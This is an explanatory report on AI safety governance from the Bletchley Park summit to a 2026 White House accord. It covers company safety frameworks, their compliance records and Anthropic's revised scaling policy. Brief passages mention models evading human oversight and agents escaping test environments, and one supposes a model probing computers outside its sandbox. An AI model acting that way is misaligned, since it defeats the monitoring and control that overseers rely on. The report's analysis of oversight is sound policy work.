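The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme began with remarks from Donelan, countries at the frontier of AI development and the taskforce. The guests then split into eight round tables, four on the risks and four on what to do about them. None of the chairs came from an AI company. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain chaired three of the round tables, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired another. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, led the discussion of national policy.

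The summit's conclusions were less favourable to developers than its guest list might suggest. According to the UK government's summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development. The group on company policies, which Donelan chaired, wanted better policies within months and stressed that they could not replace regulation. The scientists' group wanted vendors to bear the burden of proving their products safe.

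One round table, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute, did deal with harms in society. Her group called known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This is the looser sense of "existential" again, but used for the opposite purpose, to raise alarm about the problems officials had wanted to leave to others. The group also wanted better use of existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property.

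None of this was binding. The government published the summaries as chair of the summit and added that they were not British policy. The same day it published the Bletchley Declaration, which diplomats had probably agreed beforehand, given how quickly it appeared. Only governments adopted the declaration. They gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities, but imposed no duty. They also wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and they did not mention a pause.

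The governments' Declaration is wider than the summit's official scope. It mentions fairness, bias and privacy, and calls all these issues "critically important". But its programme of work covers only building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing national policies in response.

Sunak claimed the next day that every nation at the summit had signed. New Zealand was on the guest list but, according to the UK Government, joined only in October 2024. It may not have attended. Chile signed, although it was not on the guest list.

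### The smaller meeting on the second day

On 2 November Sunak convened what the programme called "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Donelan met her international counterparts. Sunak's session produced a plan for governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Companies made up a third of the summit's guest list but almost half of the parties named in the statement. The ten companies were a quarter of the industry entries on the guest list, and two of them, Google and Google DeepMind, belonged to the same corporation. Elon Musk had announced xAI only in July. China's government, Alibaba and Tencent were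 on the guest list but were not named as parties to the statement.

Civil society's role on the second day is less clear. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that civil society representatives met the leaders and developers that day. They may have spoken at the meeting, but the testing statement names none of them, and they were not partners in the outcome.

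There is a practical reason for this, since only developers could offer access to unreleased models and only governments could set up public bodies to test them. Unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable to offer. The UK government argued that the new arrangement reduced the companies' power, because until then they alone had determined whether their models were safe. This was a real change, provided the companies kept to the arrangement.

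But the format put off harder questions. Companies and governments could agree on testing that afternoon because neither side had to accept a law. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and some proposed requiring developers to prove models safe before deployment. The chair's summary lists these among "more ambitious policies" for later meetings.

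The taskforce meanwhile became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed Google DeepMind as a partner alongside the United States and Singapore. It is unusual to name a company that the institute would examine in the same sentence as two allied states, and this gives some idea of how the government saw the relationship.

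### Sunak interviews Musk

After the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Musk in public at Lancaster House in London. *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point where no job is needed'* (Villegas, 2023) reported that they talked for 50 minutes before more than 300 business leaders, and that Musk's own network, X, played the conversation. According to The Irish News' *AI will mean no work if not wanted* (2023), nobody broadcast it live or filmed it independently.

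The prime minister interviewed Musk and asked, among other things, what governments should do to "manage and mitigate" the risks. Musk supported government intervention. Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, quoted him as saying that it was still a good thing to have a referee. He also warned about humanoid robots that could chase people anywhere and might turn unfriendly after a software update. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, noted that only hours before the interview Musk had posted a cartoon mocking leaders who claimed to take AI risks seriously.

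Some commentators criticised Sunak for interviewing Musk, because they thought Musk had promoted misinformation and hate speech on X. Sunak did ask him how X moderated content. The two also agreed that Britain should do more to celebrate people who start businesses.

Musk had warned about AI for almost a decade before founding xAI, and he did not simply lobby for freedom from regulation. Still, he owned one of the ten companies in that day's session, and no one else on the stage could challenge him. When Sunak asked about employment, Musk predicted a time when AI could do everything and "no job is needed". Sunak replied that work gives people purpose. Mass automation had been outside the summit's scope, so the prime minister's most public discussion of it that week was with the owner of an AI company, and the unions were not included.

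### The open letter

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to complain. Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

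American, European and international union federations signed the letter, as did Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, as signatories. According to the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, members of the House of Lords signed too.

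The TUC published the full text. In it, the signatories complained that Sunak had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They wanted those people to take part as equals in the summit and the work that followed.

They also objected to the summit's subject, calling the meeting "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. An algorithm could fire a worker, or a lender could profile an applicant by identity or postcode. They cited biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and said a few technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

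Some of the organisers were blunter in their own comments. Kate Bell of the TUC said that it should not be "just tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group accused the government of letting companies that profit from AI set Britain's agenda. Amnesty International UK urged the summit not to concentrate on "alarmist narratives" and to move towards regulation that protects human rights.

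The UK government added the official guest list to its website on 31 October, the day after the signatories published their letter, so they could not check their complaint against it. The list supported what they had said about unions. It gave less support to their claim that big technology companies dominated the whole event, and it included two organisations that had signed the letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

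### Did the government's reasons answer the complaint?

The government defended a small meeting by saying that two days of useful discussion needed focus. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Clifford also cited the size of the venue and planned a rough split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. A meeting of 1,000 people would probably have achieved less, but a limit on numbers does not explain who was invited. Attendance reached about 150 in the end, and the government found room for Sony, Salesforce and Palantir, none of them a leading frontier developer, so it could also have found room for the TUC.

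The officials' real argument rested on the summit's scope. If the summit was only about misuse and loss of control, a union had less to contribute than a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. But the letter's signatories disputed that scope, so the government could not answer them by appealing to it. Its better argument was that other institutions were already handling discrimination and automation. That would satisfy a worker fired by an algorithm only if one of those institutions could help her, and Sunak had just said he would not rush to regulate.

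Participants at the summit asked for as much energy on current risks as on frontier ones, and some raised the danger of monopoly. But the second day's main agreement was about testing frontier models, and there was no comparable agreement on the letter's examples, unfair dismissal and discriminatory lending. Fear of distant risks may not have caused that neglect, since a government reluctant to regulate could have neglected those problems anyway.

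Sunak had a stronger case for inviting the companies. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he repeated his objection to companies being the only ones to test their models. He had ruled out a quick law, so he needed their cooperation to get outside testing. This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic were there, but not why their critics should have had a smaller part. The letter's signatories had asked for an equal seat, not for the companies to stay away.

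Sunak defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to begin with "all the world's leading AI powers". His predecessor Liz Truss had told him she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation because China uses AI to restrict freedom. Musk called the invitation essential. The open letter does not mention China, so Sunak was answering different critics, but his reasoning could also have supported the letter's signatories. If he was willing to meet a government whose values he did not share because its decisions about AI would affect everyone, he could also have invited the people those decisions would affect.

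## What did companies promise at the first two summits, and did they keep it?

At Bletchley Park, the companies agreed in loose terms to cooperate on testing. Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, they promised in much more detail to set limits on their own work. These commitments were voluntary, and no law enforces them. On the whole, the companies have been better at publishing documents than at accepting limits, although outsiders cannot see much of what they do.

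### The testing agreement at Bletchley Park

The companies agreed to less on 2 November 2023 than some later reports suggest. According to the UK government's statement of the session, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They thought models should be tested before and after release. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and run safety tests, and governments recognised their own "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also tested the models. Both groups expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice.

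No company promised to hand over a specific model by a specific date. The participants also did not agree on what testers could examine, how long they would have, or what would happen if a model did badly. Each government was to arrange testing for models developed in its own country, and most of the companies attending were American. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was supposed to be ready for the models due out in 2024.

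Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the institute early access to those models, despite agreeing to at Bletchley Park. The published statement contains no such agreement. The companies may have made a firmer promise in private, or people may have read one into the statement, which would be understandable because Sunak had boasted of "privileged access" the week before. When Computer Weekly asked the government about the missing access and about mandatory rules, it replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", which did not explain why the access was missing.

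Politico described the situation in Britain less than six months after the summit. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda letting the American AI Safety Institute examine their models directly, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for evidence that 16 companies shared non-public information with the American government, and found it only for those two.

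### What 16 companies signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All the firms from the Bletchley Park testing session signed, as did Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised that before the next summit, due in France in early 2025, it would publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would handle severe risks.

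AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the commitments, it has to set a threshold at which that risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. The company can define the threshold by what the model can do, an estimate of the risk or the safeguards around the model, but it should be possible to tell whether the model has crossed it.

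The company then tests the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If the model can help the novice, the company adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and judges how much risk is left. It may continue only if that risk is below the threshold. If no protection is good enough, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

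This is the strongest promise companies made at either summit, because it covers development as well as release. A company can lose control of a dangerous model even without releasing it, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own protections. A company with a more generous threshold could keep its word while releasing a model that another company's threshold would rule out. The signatories agreed to take advice from their home governments, but again only "as appropriate".

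Governments meant to narrow this gap. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, also in time for the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. Their examples of such risks included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. More than two years later, the September 2026 call did not define the thresholds.

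The signatories could also change their approach if they published their reasons. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

### Who published a framework?

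The promise to publish is the easiest to check, and most of the well-known signatories kept it. After Seoul, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, at first found three developers with detailed policies of the promised kind: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, soon after the deadline, METR (2025) examined nine more and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The number of policies had quadrupled within a year, probably partly because of the deadline.

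METR was comparing policies rather than checking off the signatories, so its total of 12 can't be read as a score out of 16. Officials had also added organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Progress then seems to have stalled. Williams and Freund still counted 12 companies with such frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

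At least one original signatory, Zhipu.ai (now called Z.ai), missed the deadline by more than a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the company had not published a framework by June 2026. The institute's reviewers also told the French company Mistral to publish a full framework.

A published framework may still contain little, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its content. The index's reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. They asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. The companies had already promised this in Seoul, where they accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

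xAI's failure is more serious. The reviewers found that it had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A threshold without such a procedure works like a smoke alarm that nobody has to answer. At Google DeepMind the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release independently of the executives, and at OpenAI the leadership could overrule the company's safety advisers.

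Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in American and European law approached. The voluntary frameworks had helped to shape some of those laws, including California's SB 53, and this influence may be the most lasting effect of the promise to publish. The laws also make it harder to attribute later compliance to the promise made at Seoul, because a company may now update its framework to satisfy a regulator.

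### How the index graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute gave nine companies the following grades in July 2026.

| Company | Signed in Seoul in May 2024? | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | D- | D- | F |
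| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

Seven academics and campaigners graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, two of which are shown in the table. They used public material and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach that July. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential. Outsiders can therefore read the evidence but cannot work out how the reviewers got from it to a C+.

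The institute is a campaign group, and the graders also have views. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Readers who think extinction is very unlikely will care less about the last column. The criticisms of the frameworks don't depend on how likely extinction is, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a measurable threshold.

Signing in Seoul is a poor predictor of a company's grade. Mistral signed and came last, while Alibaba scored almost the same as Z.ai despite not being among the first 16 signatories, as Z.ai was. But two companies from outside the first 16 are too few to establish a pattern, and the index measures general safety practice rather than compliance with the Seoul text.

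### What a stricter count found

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The Seoul text repeats the eight almost item by item, and its signatories affirmed them as current best practice, so the study is also a partial test of whether companies kept their Seoul promises.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Working separately, two of them answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

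The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple last with 13 per cent. The nine companies that had also signed in Seoul did somewhat better than the rest, averaging about 64 per cent.

Companies did well on promises that required little of them or helped them sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do. They did much worse at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. The researchers put the average score for it at 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, and the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests had covered every kind of risk on the White House's list.

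Some of the high marks were generous. Companies scored 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but the researchers gave credit to firms that made no models for generating either. Companies had also promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", goals so broad that almost any large firm can point to something it has done towards them.

A low score can also mislead, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish what the companies did. A firm has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclosed something about theirs.

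The scores also don't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight about 45, even though both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that fitted the commitments. The researchers wanted signatories to report within months what they had done for each commitment and what they had changed because of it.

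### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Thresholds and reports require relatively little sacrifice from a company until it has a model that it cannot make safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it would do in that situation. It had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, and many companies modelled theirs on it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is very close to what Anthropic had signed in Seoul, and many people understood it as a promise to stop if necessary, whatever anyone else did.

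But the pledge had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy, saying it might lower its own protections if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. It would then press the American government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, also points to the exception in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he grants that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that impression.

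Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, which means roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay the model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

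Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the remaining situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor, although companies are most tempted to cut corners when a race is close.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards cannot make the risk acceptable | Do not develop or deploy | Do not train or deploy | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
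| If a rival is careless | No exception stated | May lower safeguards, under a footnote | No promise to delay in a close race |
| Changing the policy | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed | Allowed, with board approval and publication |

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem: everyone would benefit if all companies stopped training models, but if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

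Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post. It had found the thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but those results did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared before the results came in. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later were also more than any single company could achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded in a study that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was not yet possible. Anthropic also wrote that governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth.

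These are serious reasons, but they also suit a company that would lose business by pausing. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is clearly ahead. Given its doubts about the tests, it could also have adopted the stricter rule of treating a model as dangerous when it cannot tell whether the model is safe. Anthropic reports that it did this with its existing safeguards, but it declined to promise the same for harder cases in the future.

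Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but came to see it more positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly measures. The company lowered none of its existing protections, and it agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, with its reasons for going ahead.

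But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps a regulator. A report that admits the risk is too high and explains why the company is continuing will not have the same effect. Anthropic also writes the reports, chooses what to redact, and is required to get an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

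Whether Anthropic broke its commitments to the governments in Seoul depends on how to read the clause in which signatories agreed to publish changes to their approaches and the reasons for them. Anthropic published both. On a generous reading, the clause applies to every commitment in the text, including the promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous, so no signatory could break that promise as long as it announced the change. A more natural reading is that companies could change how they kept risks below their thresholds but still had to keep them there. On that reading, Anthropic's new policy falls short of what it signed, because the company might go ahead in a close race with a model whose risks it considers too high. The signatories created no body to judge compliance, so nobody has the authority to decide between the two readings.

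The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His statement goes further than Anthropic's policy, in which the company still promises to delay in some situations and expects to maintain its current safeguards. The reviewers asked Anthropic to restore its pledge. In July 2026 the company issued version 3.4 of the policy with the same argument about competitors.

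That argument is weaker because Anthropic's main American rivals made the same promise in Seoul on the same day, which is how companies would normally try to solve a collective action problem. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the 16 signatories, so some competitors could have continued even if every signatory had complied. But Anthropic's fear of being overtaken if it stopped implies that it did not expect the other signatories to keep their promise. The signatories had little reason to trust one another, because no one was checking compliance and the only penalty for breaking the promise was embarrassment.

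## How has the companies' access to leaders changed since 2025?

Governments invited AI companies to Bletchley Park and Seoul to talk about safety. Since 2025 many leaders have also invited AI executives who can supply the data centres, jobs and domestic AI companies that these leaders want. The executives also use their access differently. In 2023 Sunak read out a warning that three chief executives had signed. By September 2026 two of them, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were warning the UN Security Council themselves and asking governments for rules.

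| Occasion | Who convened it | Companies | Who else took part | What governments wanted from the companies | What bound the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Emmanuel Macron, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi | Developers and investors | Governments, researchers, civil society | Investment, and the safety frameworks promised in Seoul | Nothing new |
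| New Delhi AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Modi's government | Foreign and Indian developers | Governments, researchers, civil society | Investment, data on how people use AI, testing in more languages | Voluntary pledges |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | France, in the chair | OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face | Yoshua Bengio, the Council's members | A briefing | Nothing |
| White House, 29 September 2026 | Donald Trump | Six that signed an accord, others that did not | The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees | Their word |
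| EU leaders in Dublin, 13 November 2026 | António Costa, president of the European Council | Mistral | Geoffrey Hinton | Advice on competitiveness | Nothing new, though the EU's AI Act already applied |

### Paris and New Delhi

Macron hosted the third summit in the series that Sunak had started, and replaced Sunak's label of "safety" summit with "action" summit. The frameworks and shared thresholds promised in Seoul were due by then, but many of the leaders who came to Paris were more interested in catching up with the United States and China.

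Pravda's *Musíme naskočiť na vlak umelej inteligencie, uviedol Pellegrini na stretnutí európskych lídrov* reports comments by Slovakia's president, Peter Pellegrini, after European leaders met Macron. The leaders discussed where Europe was struggling to keep up, agreed to support research and build large data centres, and wanted common rules against misuse and disinformation. Pellegrini concluded that Europe had to jump on the AI train because whoever knew how to use the technology would have a competitive advantage.

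The European Commission launched InvestAI at the summit, a programme meant to raise €200 billion. According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), it set aside €20 billion of this for "gigafactories", very large data centres with advanced chips. Private investors would have to provide much of the money, so the Commission needed the industry's goodwill as well as its expertise.

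The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, for different reasons. The American government feared too much control, and Vice-President JD Vance had used his speech to attack heavy regulation and accuse incumbents of seeking rules that suited them. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, which had been one of the subjects at Bletchley Park. The countries that did sign put no new limits on frontier developers.

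A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, AI companies made voluntary pledges to share anonymised data about how people use their systems and to improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. Neither pledge is about loss of control. Both could still be useful to a country like India, which has many AI users and few frontier developers. Only the companies know what people ask their models to do, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But the pledges were much less demanding than those made in Seoul, which included a commitment not to build a model at all if its risks were too high.

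### Executives before the Security Council

The 15-member Security Council, which deals with threats to international peace, had already held meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024. At the first, the United States objected to any use of AI for censorship or repression, while China did not want it to turn into a "runaway horse", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

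On 23 September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a meeting at which three company heads spoke, Altman in person and Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent".

Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. The leaders who had launched their joint call two days earlier had written only of "serious risks", so the head of a frontier developer was describing the danger in stronger terms than most heads of government. He also said that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing such risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Chief executives who brief governments represent their companies as well as offering expertise.

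Amodei asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger ways to evaluate and verify them, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports. Altman also asked for international standards, along with "accurate and speedy" incident reports and secure channels for governments and companies to tell each other what had gone wrong. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

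Most of this does need governments. OpenAI can report its own accidents but can't make competitors report theirs, and no company can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre. The requests also overlap with the joint call, whose signatories wanted common standards and shared incident reports. Executives were asking governments for much the same things that some governments were asking of companies, but that agreement has not been enough to get the rules under way.

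The secure channels need more thought than the rest. A company that has just learned how its agents escape from a test environment should not publish the method while other companies have the same weakness. But a private channel also lets companies and officials decide together how much everyone else may know, and national leaders learned of the summer's breaches partly through public disclosure. Altman's request would be easier to accept if it set a deadline for making each report public.

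Both executives promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. Those releases did not break the promise if the models were safe, but outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for that. Amodei also told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that everything it released was safe. That goes further than the written policy Anthropic's staff work from, which since February 2026 has contained no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor.

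The governments gave different answers:

- Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies.
- Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator. He urged countries to build up their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate by sharing best practices.
- Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, mechanisms for responding to emergencies and cooperation across borders.

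Barrot also wanted an international framework, but Kratsios's answer mattered most because the United States can veto any Council resolution and most of the leading Western developers are American. His advice suits a country that can afford its own testing institute and has frontier developers to test. It offers less to a country with neither, which would have to wait for the United States to share its findings.

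Most of the people in the chamber were foreign ministers and ambassadors, and the heads of state met some of the executives elsewhere. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The two presidents then attended a dinner whose guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Unlike conversation at a dinner, what executives tell the Security Council is on the record, and other governments can reply to it.

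### What Trump's administration had already asked for

Trump had been dealing with the same companies all year, though not at first about safety. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were among those that signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, describing the pledge as a promise that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. The companies took part as builders of data centres, and the pledge was meant to reassure voters worried about their bills.

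In June, Trump addressed safety by signing an order that asks companies to give the government early access to their models. He had postponed an earlier version, and the new one cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's view that this was the industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight. A shorter review may still be useful, but it leaves little time for slow laboratory trials such as Anthropic's.

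Officials spent two months turning the order into a framework for reviewing frontier models. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies came to the White House and agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it, and smaller AI companies were unhappy, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials may have good security reasons to keep parts of the framework secret, such as how they test a model's hacking skills, but they have much less reason to hide which models it covers. A small company that hopes to build a frontier model needs to know what the government will expect, and its established competitors were at the August meeting.

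### The accord of 29 September

Six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump met a large group of technology executives and signed a one-page document with six of them, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Bezos, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD among those who attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the much stricter promises in Seoul, so caution about commitments does not easily explain why they did not sign a milder text.

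The six agreed to four layers of control. Suppose a model in training starts probing computers outside its test environment. Under the first layer, the company monitors what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and has controls to stop it from breaking into other systems. Under the second, an internal team checks whether the monitoring caught the problem and makes sure it is fixed. Under the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines whether all of this works. Under the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and is responsible for making sure the company corrects any faults.

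This partly fills the biggest gap in the Seoul commitments, which was that each company judged its own compliance. An outsider would now check the controls, and directors could no longer say that nobody had told them. But none of the accord's four layers includes the most important part of the Seoul commitments, a level of danger at which a company has to stop training a model or keep it from the public. An auditor could confirm that a company's warning systems work, and the company could still continue after a warning.

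The board committee may also be weaker than it looks. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors, so independent directors on a committee can ask him difficult questions but know that he can replace them.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Each AI company hires its own evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the signatories did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single way to test. They said only that they would meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow common accounting standards and answer to regulators, whereas an AI evaluator that is too lenient has little to lose besides its reputation.

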